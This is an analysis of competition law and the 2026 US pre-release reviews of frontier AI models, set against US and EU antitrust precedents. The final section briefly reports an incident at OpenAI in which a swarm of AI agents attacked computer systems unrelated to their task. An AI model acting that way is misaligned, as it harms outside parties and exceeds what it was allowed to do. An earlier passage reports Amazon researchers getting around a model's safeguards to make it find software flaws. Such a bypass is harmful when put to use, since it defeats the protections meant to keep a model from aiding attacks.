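The Court of Justice applied the doctrine to abuse of dominance in 2017, in a case about the chipmaker Intel. Intel had paid Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay or cancel laptops that used a rival's chips. Intel argued that an arrangement made in China, about very few machines for Europe, could not have substantial effects there. The court held that the arrangement was part of a wider plan to keep the rival out, that the Commission could judge the effects of the plan as a whole, and that probable effects were enough. The courts later annulled most of Intel's fine for other reasons, but this part of the judgment stands.

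Suppose the United States licenses three developers, and one of them, A, provides half of the frontier AI that European businesses buy. A dozen European firms have built legal software on A's model. A then launches its own legal software and ends those firms' access to the model.

A's conduct easily satisfies the effects doctrine because A knows who its customers are, their products stop working the same day, and the licensing system leaves them only two other suppliers. European courts usually treat a 50 per cent market share as good evidence of dominance, and the cap strengthens that evidence.

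The Commission would still have to show that the refusal was an abuse. A company can normally refuse to share its property unless rivals cannot do without it, and A would argue that rivals could turn to the other two developers. But in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto system for cars, the Court of Justice relaxed that condition for platforms that their owners have already opened to others. The Commission described Meta's ban in similar terms, as a refusal of access to something built for third parties and previously open to them. A's model looks similar because A has sold it to software firms for years.

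A might reply that it stopped supplying for safety reasons, because it could not check how European customers used its model. The Commission would want to know why A's own legal software was safer. It might also be sceptical of the argument in general, since Ribera thinks competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

If A had no legal software and simply left Europe, the Commission's case would be much weaker. European customers would suffer just as much, but A would not exclude any competitor, and competition law does not generally oblige a company to do business in Europe.

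Suppose instead that A wants to keep its European customers, but a new American export law forbids it to supply them. The effects in Europe are the same. However, European courts generally don't hold a company responsible for conduct that the law forced on it, although they developed that principle mainly for laws made inside the EU. An order to supply would also require A to break American law, which is the kind of conflict the court did not find in *Gencor*. European governments would have to negotiate with the US government, because competition law has no remedy against its decision.

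An actual export law would probably fall between the two. Most export laws forbid supply *without a licence*, so the Commission could ask whether A had applied for one. If A obtained licences to supply its own European subsidiary but never applied for licences to supply its competitors, it would have made a choice that the Commission could treat as an abuse.

### Trade threats and dependence

The US government has threatened to retaliate against European technology rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. That December the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, that might themselves face restrictions. European developers need American chips, so carrying out both threats would have hurt the companies best placed to compete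 with licensed American developers.

The threats have not stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, and the WhatsApp order and the cloud designations came later. Trade seems to have affected the timing of the Google fine, since the press reported that the EU's trade commissioner held it up for several days while the two sides discussed tariffs. As with the British government's instructions to the CMA, any larger effect would be in cases the Commission decided not to open.

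Europe's dependence on the supplier could be the harder limit on the Commission. Suppose A sells $50 billion worth of AI a year, $10 billion of it in Europe. The Commission could fine A at most $5 billion, while leaving Europe would cost A $10 billion in sales every year, so A would pay, comply and stay. But if A is short of chips, it could leave Europe, sell the same computing power elsewhere and lose very little. The Commission would also struggle to collect the fine once A had no money or property in Europe, because American courts do not normally enforce foreign penalties.

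A company can also stay in the EU but hold back its newest products. In June 2026 Apple blamed the DMA for a delay to its new Siri there, and the Commission rejected the accusation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. A late frontier model could do more harm than a late phone assistant. European banks, hospitals and software firms could fall behind American ones, and with only three licensed developers they might not find an equally good model elsewhere. Some of them would probably ask the Commission to settle.

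## US government reviews of frontier model releases in 2026

The US has already imposed an export ban that cut off European customers, though on a small scale. In June 2026 the government forbade Anthropic to supply its two newest models to any foreigner, and the company withdrew its main new model from everyone for 19 days. The ban was the harshest of several steps, beginning in April, that gave the government influence over when the leading American models are released and who can use them first. The president's order and the companies' statements are public. Much of the other information, including the contents of the government's review framework, comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

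### From Mythos to the executive order

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It gave access only to about 50 organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

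By then, the White House was drafting an executive order on the reviews. The lobbying firm BGR compared the drafts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A May version gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final text allows 30.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyberattacks and to set a capability threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above the threshold. The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", early customers whom the developer and the government choose together.

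Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, because it had no reliable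 way to check users' nationality.

The government had learned that Amazon's researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported from its own tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If those results were right, the government took one company's product off the market for something its competitors' products could also do.

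Amazon's role is awkward because it both finances Anthropic and competes with it. As an investor, it stood to lose from the ban, and nothing public suggests that it wanted one. But competitors have a reason to send warnings if doing so can get a rival's product removed from sale.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the department's legal theory novel. The letter appeared to treat a model as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. Since 2009, the department had said in published opinions that remote access to software was not an export. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If the theory is sound, the department could use it against any developer with foreign customers, including all the leading ones.

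On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, with staff and computing power to help test them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce", and the department could presumably impose controls again by sending another letter.

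### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

While Anthropic's models were unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, an unnamed source told Axios. The Axios report, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), described this as the first such request before a launch. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group at the government's request, and said it did not think this should become "the long-term default". The group had around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

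OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Accounts differ on whether it needed permission. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light after further testing (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself spoke of a green light from government leaders and that it had made changes during the process, though Sam Altman did not specify them.

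Later in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government would now have to approve which companies get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a choice the developers had previously made themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and a Quartz article (2026) both repeat CNBC's account, so they do not independently confirm it. An official told CNBC that participation was voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". That could be true even if CNBC is right, since the government could approve the list of companies that get early access, leaving others to wait, without approving the release itself.

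### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the review framework that the order called for. The next day officials went through it with selected companies. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies only the test and threshold, but an official had told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

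Unnamed people briefed on the meetings described the contents to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. Their account goes further than the published order on several points:

| | Published order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models that are "state of the art" and a national security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
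| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, preferably with a nearly finished model, kept in a high-security environment |
| Developer's own staff | Not mentioned | Limited access during the review |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies |

In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. The process may change again, because Trump's Super Intelligence Force is due to report early in 2027.

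### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

The administration says developers take part by choice, and the text of the order supports this. Critics on both left and right disagree. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in another article by Conner, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every later model, which makes the reviews "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

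The critics are right about Anthropic, which for more than two weeks needed an export licence to supply Fable to foreigners. OpenAI's case is less clear. It agreed to a request, and Axios' source said that it had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. Fear of the same treatment is therefore not the whole explanation, but it may have contributed, since OpenAI had just seen its closest competitor lose its best product overnight. It would be clearer whether the reviews are voluntary if a leading developer refused one and released its model anyway.

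Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It does not object to licensing itself. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would replace the current arrangement.

### What the reviews do to competition

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the best chance to shape the rules because they commented on a draft of the framework. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia joined them at the August meetings, where one source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. Smaller companies were not entirely shut out. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also mentions a variety of smaller companies, and the White House said it was talking to "many more" than the three leaders. *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* (Schwartz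 and Palazzolo) reports that Reflection AI, a smaller American developer, had attended a briefing on the planned order.

Secrecy adds to that advantage, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that knows the rules can plan its safeguards and release dates around them. A start-up trying to raise $2 billion to train a closed model, for example, could not tell investors when it could start selling, because it would not know whether the model needed a review. It could ask the government once the model was under development, but by then it may have spent much of the money.

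Developers could train their models to pass a published test, which is a good argument for keeping the test secret, but not for keeping the timetable and confidentiality terms secret. Outsiders also cannot check whether the conditions depend on what a model can do or on which company made it, a comparison based on Stigler's lorry limits.

Anthropic went on selling its older models while Fable was unavailable, but a start-up may have no income while its model is under review. If it spends $50 million a month, it would spend about $75 million during a 30-day review and the two-week partner preview that follows, before making its first sale. Reviews also take up staff time. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and Anthropic promised to set up dedicated teams for government work.

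So far, however, the delays have fallen on the leaders. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced models to be outside the framework. A follower can use the weeks when a leader's model is under review to catch up, and would face the same delay only once it reached the frontier. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios for *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that developers had been constantly overtaking one another and that this pressure had helped to drive progress. Reviews could slow this competition even if they do not favour any developer.

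Customers may also come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. A bank's security officer would find it easier to defend buying a reviewed model if something went wrong. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared this, and TechTarget suggested that taking part in the reviews might become an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. There is little evidence of this preference in sales yet. Use of cheap Chinese open models had surged by late June on OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, so at least some customers cared more about price.

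The choice of early customers affects competition in other industries. Suppose two security firms sell software that looks for flaws in banks' systems, and only one is a trusted partner. For several weeks, that firm can find flaws its competitor would miss, and it may win contracts that last for years. When Anthropic chose the partners, it had a commercial reason to include any firm that would pay and could be trusted. Officials may have better information about threats, but they may also favour large, familiar companies or political allies. The order creates no right that a rejected firm could enforce in court. It also doesn't mention competition law, so any immunity for participants would have to come from other law.

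### The exemption for open models

The exemption for open models is the best evidence that the framework does not simply protect the leaders. If they had written the rules for their own benefit, they would probably have included their cheapest competitors. According to Axios' sources, the framework includes an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. A challenger could therefore publish a powerful open model without waiting, while OpenAI and Anthropic wait for up to 30 days.

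The exemption also suits Nvidia's chip business. Nvidia took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before.

Some developers of open models are less pleased with the exemption, because they don't know whether they could choose to submit a model for review and fear that customers will turn to closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exemption is also less useful to a start-up that must keep its model closed to charge for it. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so part of the extra competition would come from the developers that most worry US officials. Officials could come under pressure to end the exemption for that reason.

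### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a leading developer can also lose when the state has this much discretion. In early 2026, the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

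A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

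The government was divided over Anthropic. In the spring the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use the company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). One incumbent lost government business and another gained it, whereas Stigler's theory describes an industry that gets the regulation it wants. The other developers have good reason to avoid a similar dispute, and competition could also weaken if one of them delayed a product or dropped a customer to please officials.

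### Why this is not yet a cap

The reviews control releases and early access but do not limit how many companies may develop frontier models. The order does not require permission to train a model, and models below the threshold need no review. New companies are still forming. Nolan reports that in August four senior Google researchers, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start Discovery Loop, an AI company. Its investors include Google's parent company, which is also providing computing power for at least the first year.

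A review would act as a cap on the number of developers if officials could refuse newcomers indefinitely. The export controls on Anthropic came closest to that, though they applied to an incumbent and ended within weeks. If they had stayed in force, customers would have had one fewer frontier model to choose from.

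## What courts have decided about regulated and licensed firms

A licensed developer facing a competition lawsuit would probably argue first that the government already supervises it. Power companies, telephone companies and banks have made that argument in court for decades. American courts sometimes accept it even when the regulator disapproved of the conduct. European courts rarely accept it unless the law left the company no choice.

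### When American law makes a company supply its rivals

American companies can generally choose their customers. The U.S. Department of Justice traces that freedom to *Colgate*, a 1919 decision in which the Supreme Court recognised it "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly".

Otter Tail Power had such a purpose. It sold electricity to the residents of 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas under franchises that lasted 10 to 20 years. Each town had room for only one distribution network. When its franchises in four towns ran out, the citizens voted to set up their own networks, which needed wholesale power. Two of the towns, Elbow Lake and Hankinson, could get it only over Otter Tail's lines. The company refused to sell them power or to carry power from other suppliers. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, and Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise.

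In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled four to three that Otter Tail had illegally monopolised by refusing to sell power to towns or carry other companies' power to them. Otter Tail had argued that only its regulator, the Federal Power Commission, could decide whom it must supply. But the commission could not order a company to carry another company's power. It could order two networks to connect, but competition was only one of the factors it might consider. Otter Tail therefore had to supply the towns, at rates that covered its costs and on terms that the commission approved.

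Justice Potter Stewart's dissent, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 410* (1974), pointed out that Congress had considered making power companies carry each other's electricity and decided against it. He also thought competition law had little to protect, since each town would have a single supplier whoever won. That objection would be weaker in AI, where many companies can build competing products on the same model.

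*Otter Tail* is the most useful American precedent for a company that a licensed developer has cut off. Like Otter Tail, the developer would have a position that the state helped to create and would already sell the service to others. The majority also accepted that a court should consider the defence that supplying rivals would leave a company unable to serve its existing customers, and a developer short of chips could make that argument.

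The U.S. Supreme Court became much more cautious in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Verizon had once been the only local telephone company in its part of New York State. A 1996 law made it share its network with new competitors, who complained in late 1999 that it was leaving many of their orders unfilled. Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to its competitors, and had to report regularly to federal and state regulators. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act.

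All nine judges ruled for Verizon, six of them because it had not broken the Sherman Act. Verizon leased out parts of its network only because the 1996 law required it. The six contrasted this with *Otter Tail* and with a case in which an Aspen ski company stopped selling a joint lift ticket with a smaller competitor after years of cooperation. Giving up a profitable arrangement suggests that a company expects to gain more from harming its competitor. The six said even the Aspen case was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under the Sherman Act.

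They also reasoned that an antitrust case would add little, because two regulators had already caught and punished Verizon, and that it would require a court to supervise technical details it had no expertise in.

A developer that sells access to its model at a published price looks more like Otter Tail than Verizon. It would be in Verizon's position if a competitor demanded something the developer had never sold, such as the model's weights. A licensing authority that checks only security should not help the developer much, because the regulators in *Trinko* were enforcing a duty to treat competitors fairly. If Congress gave the authority a similar duty to enforce, an excluded company could complain to it but would find it harder to sue, which would leave the company worse off if the authority did nothing.

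### Essential facilities

Many access claims rest on the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must share something its competitors need and cannot reasonably build for themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and Federal Trade Commission as Amici Curiae* traces the doctrine partly to a 1912 case about railway terminals in St Louis. A group of railways controlled the terminals and the crossings over the Mississippi, and the Supreme Court made them admit other railways on fair terms. Lower courts later applied the doctrine to single companies, usually requiring the plaintiff to show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't practically duplicate it, that the monopolist has refused access, and that access is feasible.

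A cap on developers would make the second requirement easier to meet. A software company would normally have to explain why it could not train its own frontier model or use someone else's. Without a licence, it could not lawfully train one, and if the other two licensed developers had also refused it, it would have no other supplier. If either was willing to supply it, the claim would probably fail.

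However, the doctrine now has little force in American courts. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it". It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel access. Plaintiffs still cite it, but they have a better chance if they can show the defendant stopped supplying them after years of doing so. European law still has a version of the doctrine, as in the Android Auto case.

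### When regulation displaces American antitrust law

Congress sometimes states whether antitrust law applies to a regulated industry. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 preserved antitrust law, so Verizon could not claim immunity and won only because its conduct did not violate the Sherman Act. When a statute does not mention antitrust, judges decide whether antitrust law is compatible with the regulation.

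They decided that they could not in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors had sued ten investment banks that had jointly sold new shares in several hundred technology companies. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell popular shares only to buyers who paid inflated commissions, took less attractive shares as well, or promised to buy more later at higher prices. According to the text of the judgment on FindLaw, the Court relied on four factors, which would probably work out differently for a developer under the 2026 release reviews:

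| Factor | The banks | A developer under the 2026 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has legal authority over the conduct | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could regulate almost every part of a share sale | The president's order disclaims any power to require a licence |
| The regulator uses that authority | It had detailed rules and sued banks that broke them | Officials review models and help to choose early customers, but no published rule covers prices or supply |
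| The two sets of law could conflict | Only a "fine, complex, detailed line" separated legal from illegal sales talk | Possible over who gets early access, unlikely over prices |
| The conduct is central to what the regulator oversees | Selling new shares is | The security of a release is, but ordinary sales are not |

The third factor is the most surprising, because the SEC disapproved of the practices the investors were challenging. The judges worried that juries around the country would confuse illegal deals with the legitimate questions that banks ask investors, and that banks would then give up useful cooperation to avoid being sued. They also thought antitrust suits were less necessary because the SEC had to consider competition when it made rules, and investors could sue under securities law instead.

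Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the securities statutes preserve "any and all" other rights and remedies, which in his view included antitrust claims. The government had also been divided in the lower courts, where the SEC wanted complete immunity for the banks and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers wanted none.

A developer is unlikely to win antitrust immunity under *Credit Suisse* today, but it could if Congress created an agency to decide who may use frontier models. A company that had lost access might then be unable to bring an antitrust claim, even if the agency thought the developer had treated it badly. Immunity for other conduct would be less likely. The Court remarked that agreements to divide markets seemed to fall well outside the activity it was protecting, though it did not decide the point.

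### Official encouragement

Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the US government worked with industries to raise prices during the Depression. Oil companies had a code under the Act and a federal administrator. In early 1935 the large companies began buying surplus petrol from small refiners, which would otherwise have sold it cheaply. Each large company was responsible for buying from one or more refiners, which some employees called "dancing partners". The wholesale price of the cheapest grade rose from 3.5 cents a gallon in March to 4.75 cents in June. In May the Supreme Court struck down the Act's system of codes, but the companies kept buying.

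The government prosecuted the companies, which replied that officials had known of the programme, encouraged it and cooperated with it. Their claim had some basis, since until June 1935 the committee that ran the industry's code had paid the expenses of the group organising the purchases. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940, text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It ruled that the companies could not use official encouragement to show that their plan was reasonable, because price-fixing is illegal whatever its purpose. It added that officials who "winked at" the plan could not have made it legal. Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining immunity, and the companies had not used it.

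The company in *Otter Tail* also defended itself by pointing to a contract with a federal agency that barred the use of its lines to supply towns like Elbow Lake. The Court rejected this defense because government contracting officers have no power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act. A developer therefore could not justify a deal that kept rivals out of the civilian market by pointing out that a Pentagon official had signed it.

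A request from the White House, even a sincere one about national security, does not authorise developers to make agreements with each other. Congress has provided formal ways to get that authorisation. Under the Defense Production Act, for instance, companies that carry out a voluntary agreement have a defence to antitrust claims, but only if officials approved the agreement through a set procedure. *Socony* bears directly on the pending cartel suit against the AI companies. It is less relevant when a single company refuses to supply a customer, because that is not price-fixing and a court will normally consider the company's reasons.

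### Lobbying for restrictions on rivals

Companies that ask the government to exclude their competitors usually have more protection from competition law than companies that exclude them directly. The rule comes from a dispute between railways and lorry firms, the same rivalry behind the lorry limits that Stigler studied. In the 1950s a group of eastern railways paid for a publicity campaign against lorries, much of it disguised as the work of independent citizens, and helped to persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The lorry firms sued, and in *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit people from campaigning together for laws, even if they want to destroy their competitors. In *Pennington* (1965) it extended the rule to lobbying of officials.

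The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule on much less sympathetic facts in *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc* (1991). A family firm controlled more than 95 per cent of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina. The judgment on FindLaw describes the mayor and other council members as personal friends of the firm's majority owner, and the firm sometimes gave their campaigns money and free billboard space. After a newcomer, Omni, began putting up billboards in 1981, the city restricted new ones. A jury found that the city and the firm had conspired, but the Supreme Court threw out the $3 million verdict by six votes to three, as the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Shields Local Officials From Antitrust Suits* reported. The Court reasoned that the city had used a power the state had given it, and that the firm had only asked the city to do so.

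Under these rulings, OpenAI and Anthropic could lobby, separately or together, for a licence they knew their smaller competitors could not afford, even if their reasons were entirely selfish. The competitors would have to oppose the licence in Congress or challenge it under some other law. That may seem unfair to them, but if antitrust law covered this lobbying, companies could use lawsuits to punish each other for political speech, and a developer with a real warning about a dangerous product might keep quiet.

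The protection does not cover a "sham", where a company uses the government process itself, rather than its outcome, to harm a competitor. Otter Tail had backed lawsuits against towns that wanted their own networks. It lost them all, but a town could not sell the bonds to pay for its network while a suit was pending. The Supreme Court told the lower court to consider whether those suits were a sham. A developer that repeatedly filed baseless safety complaints to delay a competitor's release review could face the same question.

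Private rule-making is riskier still. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association with their own supporters to vote down plastic conduit. Many states routinely adopted the association's code as law, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying. AI developers often write safety standards together before any government adopts them. If they wrote one to keep a competitor out, they could be liable for the customers that competitor lost because of the standard itself.

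A company cannot sue the federal government under the Sherman Act for refusing it a licence. In 2004, when a maker of mail sacks tried to sue the Postal Service, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act does not apply to the United States or its agencies. The company could instead argue that officials had exceeded their powers, ignored the evidence or violated the Constitution, as Anthropic argued against the Pentagon. A court that agreed would normally tell the officials to decide again, but it would not consider whether three developers were too few.

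### European law and the state's part in the conduct

European courts ask whether the company had a choice. The leading case is *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), in which a British bookmaker complained about the organisation that held the exclusive right to take off-course pool bets on French horse races. The Court of Justice held that the bans on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. A company is immune if national law requires the conduct or removes all possibility of competing. If the law leaves some room to compete, the bans still apply to what the company chooses to do.

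Companies can lose their immunity for conduct that national law requires. Italian law once required match manufacturers to belong to a consortium that divided up production. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that a competition authority must set aside such a law if it conflicts with EU competition law. The authority cannot punish companies for what the law forced them to do before it was set aside, but it can punish them if they continue afterwards. It can also punish past conduct that the law merely encouraged, though it must take the encouragement into account.

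A regulator's approval is not enough to protect a company from competition law. Deutsche Telekom owned almost all the telephone lines into German homes, and for several years it charged competitors more to use a line than it charged its own retail customers, so competitors could not match its retail prices without losing money. The German regulator had set the wholesale price and approved the limits on retail prices. But the company could have applied to raise its retail prices, so the Court of Justice upheld a fine of €12.6 million in 2010. The European Commission had already reduced the fine by 10 per cent because of the regulator's role. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against an American telephone company a year earlier, because that company had no antitrust duty to supply its competitors.

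EU competition law also applies to member states. Article 106 of the EU's main treaty forbids them to give companies special or exclusive rights in ways that break the treaty's other rules, including Article 102's ban on abuse of dominance. Greece had given DEI, a majority state-owned power company, the rights to about 91 per cent of the public lignite deposits it had allocated. Lignite, or brown coal, was the cheapest fuel for Greek power stations, and DEI's competitors could get hardly any. The European Commission ruled against Greece in 2008. DEI argued that it had not abused its position, and won in the EU's lower court.

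The Court of Justice reversed that decision in *Commission v DEI* (2014). It held that the Commission did not need to identify an abuse by DEI, only to show that Greece had created unequal opportunities that helped DEI stay dominant. Of these cases, this one comes closest to treating a cap on developers as a competition problem in itself. Nobody could bring such a case against the US government under the Sherman Act.

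The precedent has practical limits. Article 106 binds only EU countries, so the Commission could not use it against an American licence. A licence open to every company that meets objective standards may not count as a special right, even if only three companies qualify. The remedy in the Greek case was also slow. The Commission approved a final plan for DEI to sell power to competitors only in 2021, when Greece was already closing its lignite plants.

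### The security exception in Article 346

An EU government defending such a licence would probably cite Article 346 of the same treaty. It lets a country take measures concerning the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material if the country considers them necessary for its essential security interests. The measures must not harm competition in products that are not specifically for military use. A country may also withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm those security interests.

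The courts read the Article 346 exception narrowly. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not use it to buy helicopters without open competition, because their civilian use was certain and their military use only possible. Most frontier models are similar, since the same model may write advertisements and plan military supplies. A government could probably rely on the exception for a version built for weapons, but not for a cap on the whole market. It would have to defend the cap on ordinary public security grounds and show that no milder measure would work. A company cannot invoke the exception for its own decisions.

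### One refusal under three sets of facts

In a hypothetical case, developer A supplies 70 per cent of the frontier AI that businesses buy, both in the United States and in an EU country with its own licensing law. A also sells a program that finds security flaws in banks' software. Northgate, a small company, has sold a competing program for two years. Northgate's program runs on A's model, and Northgate pays the published price to use the model. A now cuts off Northgate's access, saying that criminals could use Northgate's program to attack banks.

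*A statute orders the refusal.* In the United States, A would almost certainly win, since a court could not punish it for obeying a command from Congress. Northgate could challenge the statute on constitutional grounds, but not under the Sherman Act. In the EU country, *Ladbroke* would protect A too. But the Commission or a national authority could examine the law, and if they had it set aside, A would have to compete normally from then on. In both places, if the statute forbade supply only to companies that had failed a security check, and Northgate had passed one, A could not rely on the statute.

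*An unpublished framework encourages the refusal.* American officials can't grant immunity informally, so A would not be exempt. Northgate would still have to prove that A had a duty to supply it, and the framework would help A show that it acted out of concern for security and not to protect its own program. If the relevant part was classified, Northgate might never see it, and the government could ask the court to keep it out of the case. A would therefore have a good chance of winning even without immunity. In Europe, encouragement would at most reduce A's fine, because A could have ignored it. The government could withhold the framework under Article 346, but that might hurt A, which would need it as evidence.

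*A decides by itself.* Northgate's American case would be at its strongest here, though still uncertain. A had supplied Northgate voluntarily for two years and was giving up income from a paying customer, much as the ski company in Aspen did. There is a published price, so a court could order A to resume supply without setting the terms itself. Much would depend on whether A had also cut off customers that posed the same risk but did not compete with it. If Northgate had never been a customer, A would probably win under *Trinko*.

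In Europe, A would have to justify the refusal with evidence, and the Hilti judgment would make that harder. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails and claimed that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 the EU's lower court ruled that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous from the market. Britain had laws against dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had never taken its concerns to those authorities. A would be in a similar position if it had not reported Northgate to the licensing authority before cutting it off. A could answer that the danger is of a different kind, since nails do not help anyone rob a bank, and that officials might take too long to act. A court might accept that for a brief suspension while the authority investigated, but a permanent ban that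 left A's own program on sale would be harder to defend.

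## The AI companies' plan to slow down together and the lawsuit against it

American courts are reluctant to condemn one company's decision about whom to supply, but much stricter about agreements between competitors. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers publicly supported improving their models more slowly. Within a week, customers sued four of the companies under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans anticompetitive agreements.

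### From the essay to the lawsuit

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, but not to stop training models, so that work on safety could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, companies increasingly used AI to build the next generation of models, which was speeding up AI development. Second, in a recent incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce such dangers.

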